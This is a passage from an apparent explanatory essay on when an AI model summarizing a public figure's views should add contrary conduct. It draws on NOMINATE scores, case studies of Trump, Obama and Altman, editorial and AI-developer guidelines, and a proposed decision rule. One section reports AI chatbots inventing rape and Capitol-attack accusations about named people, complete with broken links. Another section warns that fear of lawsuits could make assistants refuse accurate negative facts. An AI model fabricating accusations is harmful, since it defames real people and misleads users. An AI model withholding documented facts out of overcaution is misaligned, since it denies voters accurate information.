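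Researchers have started to automate these comparisons. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) presents a Greek system that checks ministers' promises against the text of the laws meant to carry them out. Most earlier systems relied on news articles or fact databases. Statutes are a more reliable record of what a parliament enacted, but they don't show whether the government enforced them.

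### What a left-right score can tell

An assistant will often find the conduct of a member of the U.S. Congress already summarized as a score on a scale from liberal to conservative. The best-known such score is DW-NOMINATE, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s, according to the *About the project* page on Voteview, the website that publishes the scores.

The basic idea is to treat disagreement as distance. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2009), in *X-Politics*, imagine two senators who both vote on 500 roll calls and take opposite sides on 200, which gives a disagreement score of 200/500, or 0.40. Call them A and C, and add a senator B who disagrees with A on 50 votes (0.10) and with C on 150 (0.30). All three fit on a straight line:

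| Senator | Position on the line |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B | 0.10 |
| C | 0.40 |

Researchers can draw this line without reading any bills. Its direction is arbitrary, and they call one end "liberal" only after seeing which legislators are there and how they voted.

NOMINATE produces a similar map from individual votes. For each roll call, it estimates a cutting line with the predicted yeas on one side and the predicted nays on the other. A member on the line has a 50% chance of voting either way, and members further from it are more likely to vote with their side. The procedure fits the positions and cutting lines to match the actual votes as closely as possible. It also allows members' positions to move in a straight line over their careers, hence the "dynamic" in its full name, Dynamic Weighted NOMINATE.

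The model can fit votes very well. The Senate passed the Open Housing Act of 1968 by 71 to 20, and the model misclassified only three senators' votes. Guessing "yea" for everyone would have produced 20 errors, so the model eliminated 85% of them. At the time, the model needed two dimensions to describe voting in Congress, one of them for civil rights, but by 2007 a single dimension accounted for about 93% of members' votes.

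The score summarizes hundreds of votes on everything from taxes to judges, so it doesn't show where a senator stands on any one issue. Two senators with the same score can disagree about guns. If a user asks about a senator's record on immigration, the assistant should look up her immigration votes.

The score also doesn't show why anyone voted as they did. *Do the coordinates represent ideology?* explains that party pressure and constituents' demands probably affect the score along with ideology. A legislator can have an extreme score without being loyal to their party, though some users take such a score as a sign of loyalty. Many of Senator Ted Cruz's Republican colleagues reportedly disliked him, yet he scored further right than most of them because he tended to disagree with them from the right.

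In the reverse case, NOMINATE placed Ocasio-Cortez among the moderate Democrats in 2019, largely because she sometimes broke with her party from the left. She was the only Democrat to vote nay on one of those votes, and the model gave her a 1.8% chance of doing so even from her moderate position, according to Voteview. Fowler and Lewis studied the same problem in the Congress of 2021–2022 with a related standard model, which ranked the six progressive Democrats known as the Squad between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House. When they allowed for protest votes, in which majority-party members vote against bills they prefer to existing law, the six were among the seven most liberal members.

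Such votes make up only about 1% to 3% of the total, according to the University of Chicago's *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds*. Fowler and Lewis found that most other members' scores hardly changed, and that the correction matters less for NOMINATE than for the model they started from. The scores are therefore a decent guide to how most members generally vote. But an assistant that called Ocasio-Cortez a moderate because of her score would be wrong about both what she has said and what she has done.

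### Speech and confidential surveys

Votes and speeches are both imperfect guides to belief. *Speech-Based Measurement of Polarization Using Text-as-Data* (Engström, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026) compared what Swedish members of parliament said in debates with their answers to a confidential survey, which asked them to rate policy proposals from 1 (very good) to 5 (very bad). The study covered nuclear power, NATO, defence spending and refugees over seven rounds between 1998 and 2022.

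For each member and issue, the researchers retrieved the three most relevant excerpts from the previous year's speeches. A language model then placed the member on the survey's scale, or chose "no opinion" if the excerpts didn't make the member's position clear. The researchers averaged the results by party, year and issue and compared them with the survey averages. The rank correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.87 for GPT-5-mini, where 1 means an identical ranking. Two smaller models did much worse, at 0.66 and 0.44.

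Engström and colleagues conclude that speeches measure public signalling and surveys measure private attitudes, which overlap but are distinct. A member may speak in line with the party while privately holding a milder view, or avoid an issue that divides the party. They also report that positions in speeches were more extreme, but their evidence for this is weaker. For most parties, GPT-4.1's estimates were higher than the survey's by roughly a quarter to three fifths of a point. Higher numbers mean more opposition to the proposal, so this difference would put a party that favoured it closer to the middle. Its estimates also put the parties slightly closer together overall than the survey did.

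The study used party averages from one country, so it can't show that any particular politician says one thing and thinks another. Survey answers also aren't actions. Language models seem able to extract stated positions from long documents. In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) had models summarize and score 235 party manifestos in 21 languages, and the scores closely matched experts' ratings.

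### Donald Trump and the national debt

On 31 March 2016, Trump told Bob Woodward and Robert Costa of The Washington Post that he would get rid of the national debt. The debt figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Debt Levels on Presidential Inauguration Days* (2021).

| | Trump's first term |
|---|---|
| Statement | He would eliminate the debt, then about $19 trillion, "over a period of eight years" |
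| Action | He signed a large tax cut in 2017 and pandemic relief laws in 2020; the debt rose from $19.95 trillion to $27.75 trillion |
| Control | Partial: Congress passes tax and spending laws, and the economy affects revenue |
| Fair conclusion | The debt grew by 39%, and it was growing before the pandemic; the total alone doesn't show that he never meant to reduce it |

The debt total is an outcome, while the laws Trump signed are his recorded actions. The distinction matters because a new president inherits a budget already mostly settled for that fiscal year, and new policies take time to affect the totals, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

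Trump's best explanation for the increase in the debt is the pandemic. The debt was $23.2 trillion at the end of March 2020, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Federal Debt*, so about $4.5 trillion of the $7.8 trillion increase came in his last ten months. ProPublica reported that economists agreed heavy borrowing was necessary in that crisis. But the other $3.3 trillion came earlier, while the economy was growing and unemployment was low. ProPublica attributes the rising deficits to the 2017 tax cut and a lack of restraint on spending. Trump had promised "a very big tax cut" in the same 2016 interview. He expected better trade deals to pay down the debt, so he may have seen no conflict between the two promises.

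Trump also weakened his pledge to pay off the national debt in eight years before he was elected. When Fortune asked about paying it off in ten years, he correctly denied having said ten, then said he could pay off "a percentage" of it, according to Mediaite's *Trump Flip-Flops on Promise to Completely Eliminate America’s Debt*. An answer that quotes only the first interview leaves out this change, though the debt didn't fall during his first term, so he had not met even the weaker pledge by January 2021. His eight years had not run out by then, and he returned to office in 2025, so a current answer should add the figures since then.

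### Barack Obama and the leak prosecutions

Obama pledged openness in one of his first official acts as president. Critics often contrast that pledge with his administration's prosecutions of people who gave secrets to the press.

| | Obama's two terms |
|---|---|
| Statement | A memorandum of 21 January 2009 promised "an unprecedented level of openness in Government" |
| Action | The Justice Department and the Army charged at least eight people over leaks, more than under all earlier presidents combined |
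| Control | Partial: he chose the attorney general and set policy, but by custom presidents don't direct individual prosecutions |
| Fair conclusion | He promised openness and his administration prosecuted leakers at a record rate; whether these conflict depends on which promise is meant |

Totals vary because people disagree about which cases count as leaks to the press. The eight include Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, and Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor.

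The broad pledge fits these cases poorly, because the memorandum told agencies to disclose information "consistent with law and policy" and the leakers were accused of breaking laws on classified information. Obama argued in a May 2013 speech that some secrets protect people in the field and that the government has to enforce the law against those who reveal them. He also said that leak investigations might discourage journalism and that reporters should not face legal risk for doing their jobs. Other actions fit the pledge better. In 2012 he signed a law strengthening protection for federal whistleblowers, and in 2017 he commuted most of Manning's sentence.

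A narrower promise makes a stronger case against Obama. His 2008 campaign said that government employees who speak out about waste and abuse "should be encouraged rather than stifled". In April 2010 the Justice Department indicted Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had talked to a Baltimore Sun reporter about a wasteful surveillance programme. The charges were for keeping classified documents, obstruction and false statements. The investigation had begun under George W. Bush, but prosecutors could have dropped the case after Obama took office in 2009. They gave up the serious charges in 2011, when Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Drake's prosecution conflicts with the campaign's promise, although the record doesn't show that Obama personally decided to prosecute him.

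### Sam Altman and OpenAI's lobbying

With business executives, an assistant also has to distinguish the person's statements and actions from the company's. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to weaken parts of the draft AI Act. Documents from the European Commission showed that the company had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high risk", a category with strict legal duties.

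Altman's testimony and OpenAI's European paper are in tension, but they don't clearly contradict each other. Altman was talking about licences for the most powerful systems, while the paper, written about eight months earlier, was about how to classify GPT-3, a much weaker one. OpenAI said policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. A fair answer would say that Altman called for licensing of advanced AI and that his company had earlier lobbied against strict rules for its existing products.

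The same care applies to OpenAI's August 2024 letter opposing a California AI safety bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed it and argued that the federal government should regulate such risks. Altman had proposed a national agency, so the letter's opposition to a state law didn't contradict him. His earlier testimony conflicts more directly with what he told another Senate committee in May 2025, that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous". These two statements are evidence that his position changed, even without a lobbying record.

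U.S. lobbying disclosure forms list the issues and bills that lobbyists discussed, but companies don't have to say which side they took. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, but those figures don't show what it supported or opposed. To establish a company's position, an assistant needs a letter, a position paper or a proposed amendment.

A chief executive is responsible for what the company does, so "OpenAI, which Altman leads, lobbied against the rule" is fair, but "Altman lobbied against the rule" needs evidence that he took part. Personal political donations should likewise be attributed to the person who made them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group launched in 2025 that wants one national AI framework in place of separate state laws. Because this was Brockman's own conduct, it belongs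 in an answer about him more than in one about Altman.

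## Deciding how much contrary conduct to include

An assistant that finds a real conflict between someone's words and conduct has to decide whether to mention it. Suppose a user asks what Barack Obama thought about open government. An answer that only described the views he set out in a memorandum the day after he took office would be accurate. Adding his administration's leak prosecutions would keep it accurate but give a very different picture of him. Encyclopedia editors, broadcasters and AI developers have written rules that bear on this choice, though not with quite this case in mind.

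### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia's main rule on content, neutral point of view, requires editors to represent the significant published views on a subject "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Under the related idea of due weight, each view gets space according to its prominence in reliable sources. The same applies to incidents, so even a well-sourced story can take up more of an article than it deserves. To decide how much to write about the leak cases, an editor would look at how much of the serious writing on Obama's presidency discusses them.

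Due weight is a good starting point for an assistant, but press coverage doesn't reflect conduct evenly. Reporters are more likely to cover a vote that breaks a promise than the many votes that keep it, so a summary in proportion to coverage would overstate how often well-known politicians contradict themselves. A state legislator, by contrast, may have broken several promises that no reporter covered.

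Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy also restricts the use of what people publish about themselves. Editors may use a subject's press releases or personal website only if the material is "not unduly self-serving", makes no claims about third parties or about events not directly related to the subject, and leaves no reasonable doubt that the subject wrote it. Editors could readily cite a candidate's page for her support of rent control, but not for a claim that she has done more for tenants than any other senator, because that claim is self-serving and also concerns her colleagues. These conditions don't cover when an editor should include her votes alongside her stated positions.

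The policy's advice on public figures comes closer to an answer. If an allegation or incident is "noteworthy, relevant, and well documented", it belongs in the article even if the subject dislikes it, and editors should include any denial. But a biography may run to ten thousand words and nearly always has room for one more documented incident, whereas a single sentence on contrary conduct would take up a quarter of a four-sentence answer from an assistant.

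Wikipedia discourages titles such as "Criticisms of X" because they confine an article to one side's views. An assistant creates the same problem if it sets aside a paragraph for a politician's contradictions, because it will then look for material to fill it.

### Due impartiality at the BBC

The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, asks its journalists for "due impartiality". Its editorial guidelines define "due" as "adequate and appropriate to the output", given the subject, the audience's likely expectations and any signposting that affects them. They don't require equal time for every view or neutrality on every question.

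Signposting helps readers know what a summary will cover. If a presenter announces a party leader's speech, nobody expects a review of her voting record. An assistant can set the same expectation by opening its answer with a phrase such as "In her public statements".

The guidelines also normally give people a right of reply to serious criticism. An assistant can't call a senator's office before it answers, so the closest substitute is to search for a response the senator has already published. BBC editors can also achieve impartiality on some subjects across a series of programmes, but an assistant has to be fair within one answer because the user may never ask a second question.

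The BBC leaves its editors to judge what is "appropriate". A newsroom has senior people who can argue about that judgment and audiences who complain when it goes wrong. An assistant makes the same judgment in seconds, usually with nobody else checking it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Questions about a politician's views are often like this, because few users say whether they also want the politician's voting record.

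According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new Spec keeps objectivity as one of its stronger defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not choose one by guessing what they want to hear. If a user's earlier messages show that he admires a senator, the assistant should therefore mention votes that contradict her stated positions as readily as it would for any other user. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

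Another passage in the new Spec can support either choice. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which seems to favour answering the literal question. Under the next paragraph, however, the model should consider "how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences" or a chance to think more carefully. A user who asked for Obama's views might be glad to hear about the prosecutions. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in hard cases.

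The previous version of the Model Spec, from October 2025, was more specific about omission. It counted "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a way of steering users, and defined lying by omission as "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth" (OpenAI, 2025). This is a sensible test, but the word "deliberately" leaves a gap. An assistant that never searches for a senator's votes can't deliberately withhold them, so the test only works if the assistant also has a duty to look.

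In the old Spec's examples, OpenAI accepted unrequested criticism when it helped to explain the subject and rejected it when it amounted to a lecture. When a user asked whether it was OK to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI rejected an answer that dwelt on unfinished struggles for equality, because the user hadn't asked about them and the answer implied that there was a correct way to celebrate. But when a user asked what a jirga is (a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan), the approved answer mentioned that some rulings have drawn criticism for violating national law or human rights standards. And if a user asked for the story of Tiananmen Square, OpenAI considered it evasive to describe the monuments and leave out the massacre of 1989. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar in philosophy and practice, so these examples are probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants.

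Users can change these defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the October rewrite, explains that only explicit instructions could override truthfulness and objectivity. Someone who asks for "just her stated positions" should get only those. Developers building products on OpenAI's models also have broad latitude, so a campaign might create a chatbot that presents only its candidate's side. OpenAI promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT itself.

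Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) asks the model to avoid "unsolicited political opinions", to use neutral terms where possible and to "maintain factual accuracy and comprehensiveness when asked about any topic". An assistant can mention a vote without breaking the rule against unsolicited opinions, because a vote is a fact. But the choice of which vote to mention can express an opinion, and the guidance doesn't say when it does. The request for comprehensiveness doesn't settle which votes to include either, since taken literally it would put a senator's whole career into every answer.

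Under the same guidance, Claude should describe each side's views in ways that side would "recognize and support". This standard is excellent for stated positions but too generous for conduct, because a senator's supporters may not recognize any fair account of a promise she broke.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. The constitution says Claude should "actively share relevant information by default", though other considerations can outweigh this. It also bars Claude from deliberately creating false impressions through "technically true statements or selective framings". It asks for balance on contested questions but warns that this doesn't justify false balance.

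These passages support mentioning contrary conduct more clearly than the even-handedness guidance does. But they leave Claude to decide what is relevant, and a politician's supporters and opponents disagree about that. Under all the companies' rules, an assistant shouldn't mislead through its choice of facts, but none of the rules defines how serious a contradiction must be before leaving it out counts as misleading.

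### The U.S. government's purchasing rules

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells U.S. agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles.

The order's first principle is "truth-seeking". Models have to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is "ideological neutrality". Models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one such dogma. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

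The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies in memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. The guidance relies mostly on documentation. Vendors have to supply an acceptable-use policy, a description of the model and its limits, help material for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as system prompts or the results of bias tests. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The order has no expiry date, so it binds agencies until a president revokes or replaces it.

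The order applies only to what agencies buy, so it doesn't regulate what ChatGPT tells a voter at home, although a company may find it easier to train one model for both markets. Its two principles can conflict when a politician's conduct contradicts their words. Truth-seeking suggests that an assistant should mention a well-documented broken promise, but the politician's supporters could call that a partisan judgment, and the order has no test for telling a neutral selection of facts from a partisan one. The exception for visible judgments is more helpful, because if an assistant explains which conduct it chose and why, the reader can see the judgment and disagree with it.

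### Stated views only

The simplest policy is to report only what the person has said, because that is what the user asked for. A good reference librarian asked for a candidate's platform hands it over without comment. The policy also treats every politician alike and is easy to check, since anyone can compare the answer with the source.

The best argument for leaving out contrary conduct unless the user asks for it is that including it is editorializing. The assistant picks one action out of hundreds, puts it next to a promise and lets the reader infer hypocrisy. A newspaper columnist does this too, but her readers know that she is a columnist and can read a rival. A popular assistant might add the same contrast to millions of conversations. The contrast might also be mistaken, since even the trained readers in Thomson's pledge research often disagreed about what a manifesto had promised.

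Anthropic has trained Claude on a trait that reflects a similar worry, in which the model says it is not its place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives". A user who wants a senator's record can ask for it.

An assistant that reports only stated views favors the politicians with the best copywriters, because campaigns write their own issues pages, and some now write them for assistants to copy. Users may not know there is a contrary record to ask about. Ordinary readers also take "she supports stronger tenant protections" to describe what she would do in office. If she has voted against every such bill for ten years, the sentence leaves them with a false belief, even though she did say it.

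A summary can deceive by omission even if every statement in it is true, just as a seller can mislead a buyer by mentioning the new roof but not the flooded cellar. Leaving out votes that contradict a stated position is also open to the charge of editorializing, because it is a choice about which facts the reader gets. That charge is stronger against loaded wording or a weak comparison than against a plain sentence that gives a vote and its date.

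### Always adding the record

The opposite policy is to add the relevant record every time. Its main attraction is that the assistant doesn't have to decide who deserves scrutiny. If every answer about any senator's views includes that senator's votes, supporters can't complain that the assistant singled their senator out. The policy also helps people who don't think to ask about the record, such as someone who searches for a name and a topic and reads only the summary. Many people who look up candidates' positions are deciding how to vote, and for them the record is usually more useful than the platform.

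The assistant would still have to choose which conduct to include. A senator with twenty years in office may have cast dozens of votes on immigration, and "the relevant record" could mean any five of them. Readers are less likely to notice this choice than a choice about whether to include conduct at all.

The policy is also unfair to people with long careers. Every compromise an incumbent made would appear beside her promises, while a challenger who has never held office would have only promises. Someone comparing the two answers might conclude that the challenger is more sincere, when he simply hasn't had a chance to break his word. Executives of private companies would also benefit, because much of what they do leaves no public record.

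Most of the added material would be dull. Governments keep most of their promises at least in part, so the comparison would usually produce a list of votes that match the statements. Someone with a narrow question, like the West Virginia voter who only wanted to touch on immigration, doesn't need that list. Each extra comparison also adds a chance of making a mistake about a living person.

### Adding it when silence would mislead

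The middle policy is to mention contrary conduct only when leaving it out would mislead the reader. This policy fits the developers' written rules best. Under it, an assistant gives a short answer when asked what a candidate's website promises and a fuller one when asked where she really stands. It can leave out a minor inconsistency without hiding anything important.

The obvious weakness of this policy is that someone has to judge what would mislead. A model trained on hostile coverage of one party may flag omissions as misleading whenever the subject is from that party, but not when the subject is from the opposing party. The other two policies are cruder but leave less room for this bias. This policy is also harder to test, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a particular omission misleads.

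This objection is serious, but both alternatives also require judgment, which is a reason to spell that judgment out. An assistant that reports only statements relies on what the public figure chose to say, while one that always adds the record still chooses which actions to list, without showing readers how it chose. A stated rule at least lets other people check whether the assistant followed it. The best policy is therefore to add contrary conduct when leaving it out would mislead, as long as the assistant applies the same written test to everyone.

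### A decision rule

The test has four parts:

1. Relevance: the action concerns the same issue as the stated position, and the pair passes the five tests for a contradiction.
2. Strength of evidence: an official record or solid independent reporting documents the action.
3. Importance: the action had real consequences, or it represents a pattern in the person's conduct on the issue.
4. The reader's purpose: the action matters for what this user is trying to find out.

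The first two are requirements. If an action fails either one, the assistant shouldn't present it as contrary conduct, however important it would be if true. This matters most for shocking accusations with weak evidence, which the assistant would otherwise include for their importance alone.

How much contrary conduct to include depends on both the importance of the conduct and the user's purpose. When a user asks only what someone says, the assistant should include an action only if it is important enough to change what the statement means. A single vote against a tenants' bill would not meet that standard, but ten years of such votes would. When the user asks where someone stands, the answer should include any substantial action on the issue. When the user wants help deciding how to vote, the assistant should cover the main actions that support the person's claims as well as those that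 contradict them.

If the assistant is still unsure whether to include an action, it can imagine the user later reading the full record. The answer should include the action if the user would reasonably feel misled by its omission, but not if they would merely find it interesting.

Applied to people whose conduct earlier sections examined, the rule gives these results:

| Question | Conduct | Decision |
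|---|---|---|
| What does Sam Altman say about licensing AI? | OpenAI's 2022 lobbying over GPT-3 | Leave it out, because it concerned a different policy; include his 2025 testimony, because it is a newer statement |
| What is Anthony Albanese's view of the tax cuts he inherited? | His government's 2024 changes to them | Include them with his reason, because the old promise no longer describes his position |
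| Does Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want government shutdowns to end? | Her 2019 vote against a bill to reopen the government | Leave it out, or give it with her objection to funding the immigration agency |
| What did Obama promise people who expose waste? | The indictment of Thomas Drake | One sentence that names the Justice Department, and one on the 2012 whistleblower law |
| Can I trust Donald Trump's promises on the national debt? | The 2017 tax cut and the rise in the debt | A paragraph that also covers the pandemic and his weaker second pledge |

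The Obama case is the hardest to decide. The user asked only what Obama had promised, and Obama's own part in the prosecution of Drake is unclear. But the promise was about people like Drake, and a reader who later learned of the prosecution might well feel misled if the answer had left it out. The 2012 law belongs in the answer too, because it is important conduct on the same issue and mentioning only the indictment would mislead the reader in the other direction.

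When the assistant leaves conduct out, it can still offer to go through the record. The offer takes half a sentence and suits someone who asked a narrow question. It isn't enough when the conduct would reverse the impression the answer gives, because many readers won't take it up.

### The same threshold for allies and opponents

An assistant can check its threshold by swapping the names. Before it adds a sentence about a Democrat's broken promise, it should ask whether it would add the same sentence about a Republican who had done the same thing, on equally good evidence. The same check works for omissions. If an assistant would excuse one president because Congress controls spending, it has to excuse the other for the same reason.

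Applying the same threshold to two candidates won't always produce equal answers. If one candidate has broken three major promises and her opponent has broken none, a fair summary of the first will contain more contrary conduct. Adding a trivial inconsistency to the opponent's summary to make the two match would be false balance. Developers' tests often compare the depth and tone of paired answers, so such a difference could lower an assistant's score even when the records justify it.

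Assistants should treat their own developer's executives the same way, since ChatGPT has to answer questions about Altman and Claude has to answer questions about Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. An assistant that reports a senator's reversals should also report Altman's change of mind on licensing. The 2025 Model Spec covered the related case of criticizing the company. When a user asked for a critique of OpenAI's decision not to release all its models openly, OpenAI approved an answer that gave one and rejected a refusal to criticize the company.

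The user's loyalties shouldn't change the threshold for including contrary conduct either. OpenAI wrote that for objective questions, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. An assistant should therefore cite the same votes whether the user asks "Why is she so good on rent?" or "Why is she so bad on rent?"

### Allegations, charges, findings and admissions

Contrary conduct has to be a recorded action, and an accusation isn't one. When a newspaper reports that a former aide has accused a governor of taking bribes, the record shows that the aide made the accusation, but whether the governor took bribes is still unknown. Assistants summarizing such reports need to keep track of whether each claim has been alleged, investigated, or proven.

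| Status | What has happened | What an answer can say |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | Someone has accused the person | Who made the accusation and when, and how the person responded |
| Charge | A prosecutor or regulator has formally accused the person | What the charge is, and whether it is still pending |
| Finding | A court or official body has reached a decision | What it decided, and whether there is an appeal |
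| Admission | The person has acknowledged something | Exactly what the person acknowledged |

Drake's case shows why the exact stage of a prosecution matters. He was indicted, but prosecutors later dropped the serious charges and he pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanour. An answer that mentions only the indictment is true but incomplete, and it would be false to say he admitted the serious charges.

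Findings also differ in strength. A criminal conviction in the United States requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil cases require only that a claim is more likely true than not. An assistant should describe a defendant who loses a civil case as "liable", not "guilty". A settlement usually isn't a finding or an admission. Roy Cooper's administration made commitments when it settled with the NAACP, but the agreement alone doesn't prove that prison conditions were unlawful.

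The biographies of living persons policy sets a useful minimum for allegations by telling editors to leave out an accusation against a public figure if they can't find multiple reliable third-party sources that document it. The sources have to be independent of each other, and the accusation has to bear on the question. If a user asks for a senator's views on farm subsidies, the answer should leave out an unproven claim about her marriage, even if every newspaper has covered it.

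Putting two true facts together can amount to an allegation. "She accepted $50,000 from landlords and then voted against rent control" suggests that the money bought the vote. The donation and the vote may both be on record while the connection is a guess. The assistant should report the donation only if it is relevant in its own right, and if nobody has shown a link, the assistant should say so.

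### False statements about Robby Starbuck and Marsha Blackburn

Two lawsuits show what can happen when an assistant gets such claims wrong. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025, saying its assistant had falsely told people that he took part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the U.S. Capitol. He said he was at home in Tennessee that day. He had learned of the claim in 2024, when a Harley-Davidson dealership he had angered posted a screenshot of it. They settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. That October he sued Google in Delaware over other false statements, including invented accusations of sexual assault. Google replied that most of his claims concerned errors by an earlier chatbot, Bard, and that it had dealt with them in 2023. It then asked the court to dismiss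 the case.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote to Google's chief executive the same month to complain about Gemma, a Google model meant for developers. When someone asked Gemma whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, it described an accusation that nobody had made and supplied links that led to error pages or unrelated articles. It placed the supposed events during a 1987 state senate campaign, eleven years before she first ran for that office. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try its models, and said it had never intended the model for factual questions from consumers.

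Opening the links would have shown that they didn't support the story about Blackburn, and her official biography would have ruled out the date. When a search finds no accusation, an assistant should say that it found none. Adding "allegedly" to an invented story doesn't help, because readers take the word to mean that a real person made the accusation. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ranked giving no answer above a hedged wrong answer, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one.

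Developers' legal risk is still uncertain. Public figures who sue for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This standard is hard to apply to a model that has no intentions in the ordinary sense. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The court noted that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it and that ChatGPT warns users it can make mistakes. A developer might fare worse in court if its model kept repeating a claim after a complaint.

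Under the traditional rule, someone who repeats a defamatory accusation can be liable even if they name the accuser. But many states protect fair and accurate reports of court cases and other official proceedings, which is another reason to prefer a court filing to a blog post about it.

Blackburn described the false story as part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Two cases, hers and Starbuck's, are too few to establish a pattern, and assistants have made similar mistakes about people who aren't known as conservatives. In 2023, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had said he was convicted for his part in a bribery scandal, when he had been the whistleblower.

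Fear of lawsuits could also make assistants too cautious. If a developer trains its model to avoid anything negative about living people, voters lose accurate information, and the politicians who most often threaten to sue get the kindest summaries. The Starbuck and Blackburn complaints were about events that never happened. Reporting a dated roll call or a court judgment carries far less risk because truth is a defence to defamation, so an assistant that has checked the record has little reason to leave it out.

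## Writing the answer

"What were Thomas Jefferson's views on slavery?" is a useful worked example because the evidence is plentiful and his words and conduct differ so much. Jefferson, who drafted the Declaration of Independence and became the third U.S. president, owned people from the age of 21 until he died in 1826. A question about someone's "views" is mainly about stated positions. But Jefferson's contrary conduct is so substantial that leaving it out would mislead almost any reader, so it belongs in the answer under the decision rule.

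### The evidence

Jefferson's best-known condemnation of slavery is in his 1785 book *Notes on the State of Virginia*. In *Query XVIII*, one of its chapters, he described the master's side of slavery as "unremitting despotism" and hoped for "a total emancipation" with the masters' consent. In *Query XIV*, he proposed that Virginia free everyone born after a certain date, educate them at public expense, and settle them somewhere else when the women reached 18 and the men 21. He feared that if those freed stayed, the two races would fight until one destroyed the other. He also argued at length that Black people were by nature inferior to whites in reason and imagination, before calling this conclusion "a suspicion only".

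Jefferson also took some action against slavery. A clause he wrote in 1784 would have barred slavery from the new western states after 1800. In notes for a French encyclopedia two years later, he recorded that six states had voted for the clause and three against, while a tenth state's delegates had split. The clause needed seven states to pass, so he wrote that one more delegate's vote could have stopped "this abominable crime" from spreading. As president, he signed the 1807 act that banned bringing enslaved people into the country from abroad.

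In 1814 Edward Coles, a younger Virginian, urged Jefferson to lead a movement for emancipation. In his reply, Jefferson called the lack of progress "a mortal reproach to us" but declined, because "this enterprise is for the young". He advised Coles to keep the people he owned and treat them well. Coles wrote back that he would leave Virginia and free them. According to Monticello's *Thomas Jefferson*, during the dispute of 1819–20 over slavery in Missouri, Jefferson favoured letting it spread west, on the theory that this would improve enslaved people's lives and bring emancipation sooner.

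Monticello, Thomas Jefferson's plantation, is now a museum with its own researchers. Its *Slavery FAQs* puts the number of people he enslaved at more than 610, and another Monticello page gives 607, so "more than 600" is true on either count. He sold more than 110 of them, mainly for financial reasons, and gave 85 to relatives.

The number of people Jefferson freed depends on what "freed" means. Monticello's list of names includes two men he freed in the 1790s and five he freed in his will. It also includes three people who left and whom he did not pursue, which would explain the total of ten in the FAQs. The total is nine on another page. "Formally freed seven" is the safest wording because a reader can check it against names and dates. His heirs sold 156 people at auctions in 1827 and 1829, after his death. An answer should attribute those sales to his estate, which owed $107,000.

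Jefferson's sales of enslaved people contradict his stated positions somewhat more clearly than his owning them does. He wanted the law to end slavery gradually, and he told Coles that until then owners should look after the people they held. But he also warned Coles against selling them to owners "whose usage of them we cannot controul", and said this had always been his opinion, though he had sold 71 people in three sales in the 1780s and 1790s. In 1788 he had also told a French abolitionist that nobody would be "more willing to encounter every sacrifice" to end slavery, which is hard to reconcile with his freeing only seven people.

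### Three versions

All three versions below use accurate quotations and figures. Bold marks the wording that does most to shape the reader's judgment.

The first draws on his antislavery statements:

> **Thomas Jefferson was a lifelong advocate of abolition.** He called slavery an "abominable crime" and hoped for "a total emancipation". In 1784 he proposed barring it from the new western states, and the proposal failed by a single vote. **As president, he ended the slave trade.** He **never stopped believing** that freedom would come, and wrote in 1821 that it was "written in the book of fate".

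The second treats those statements as hypocrisy:

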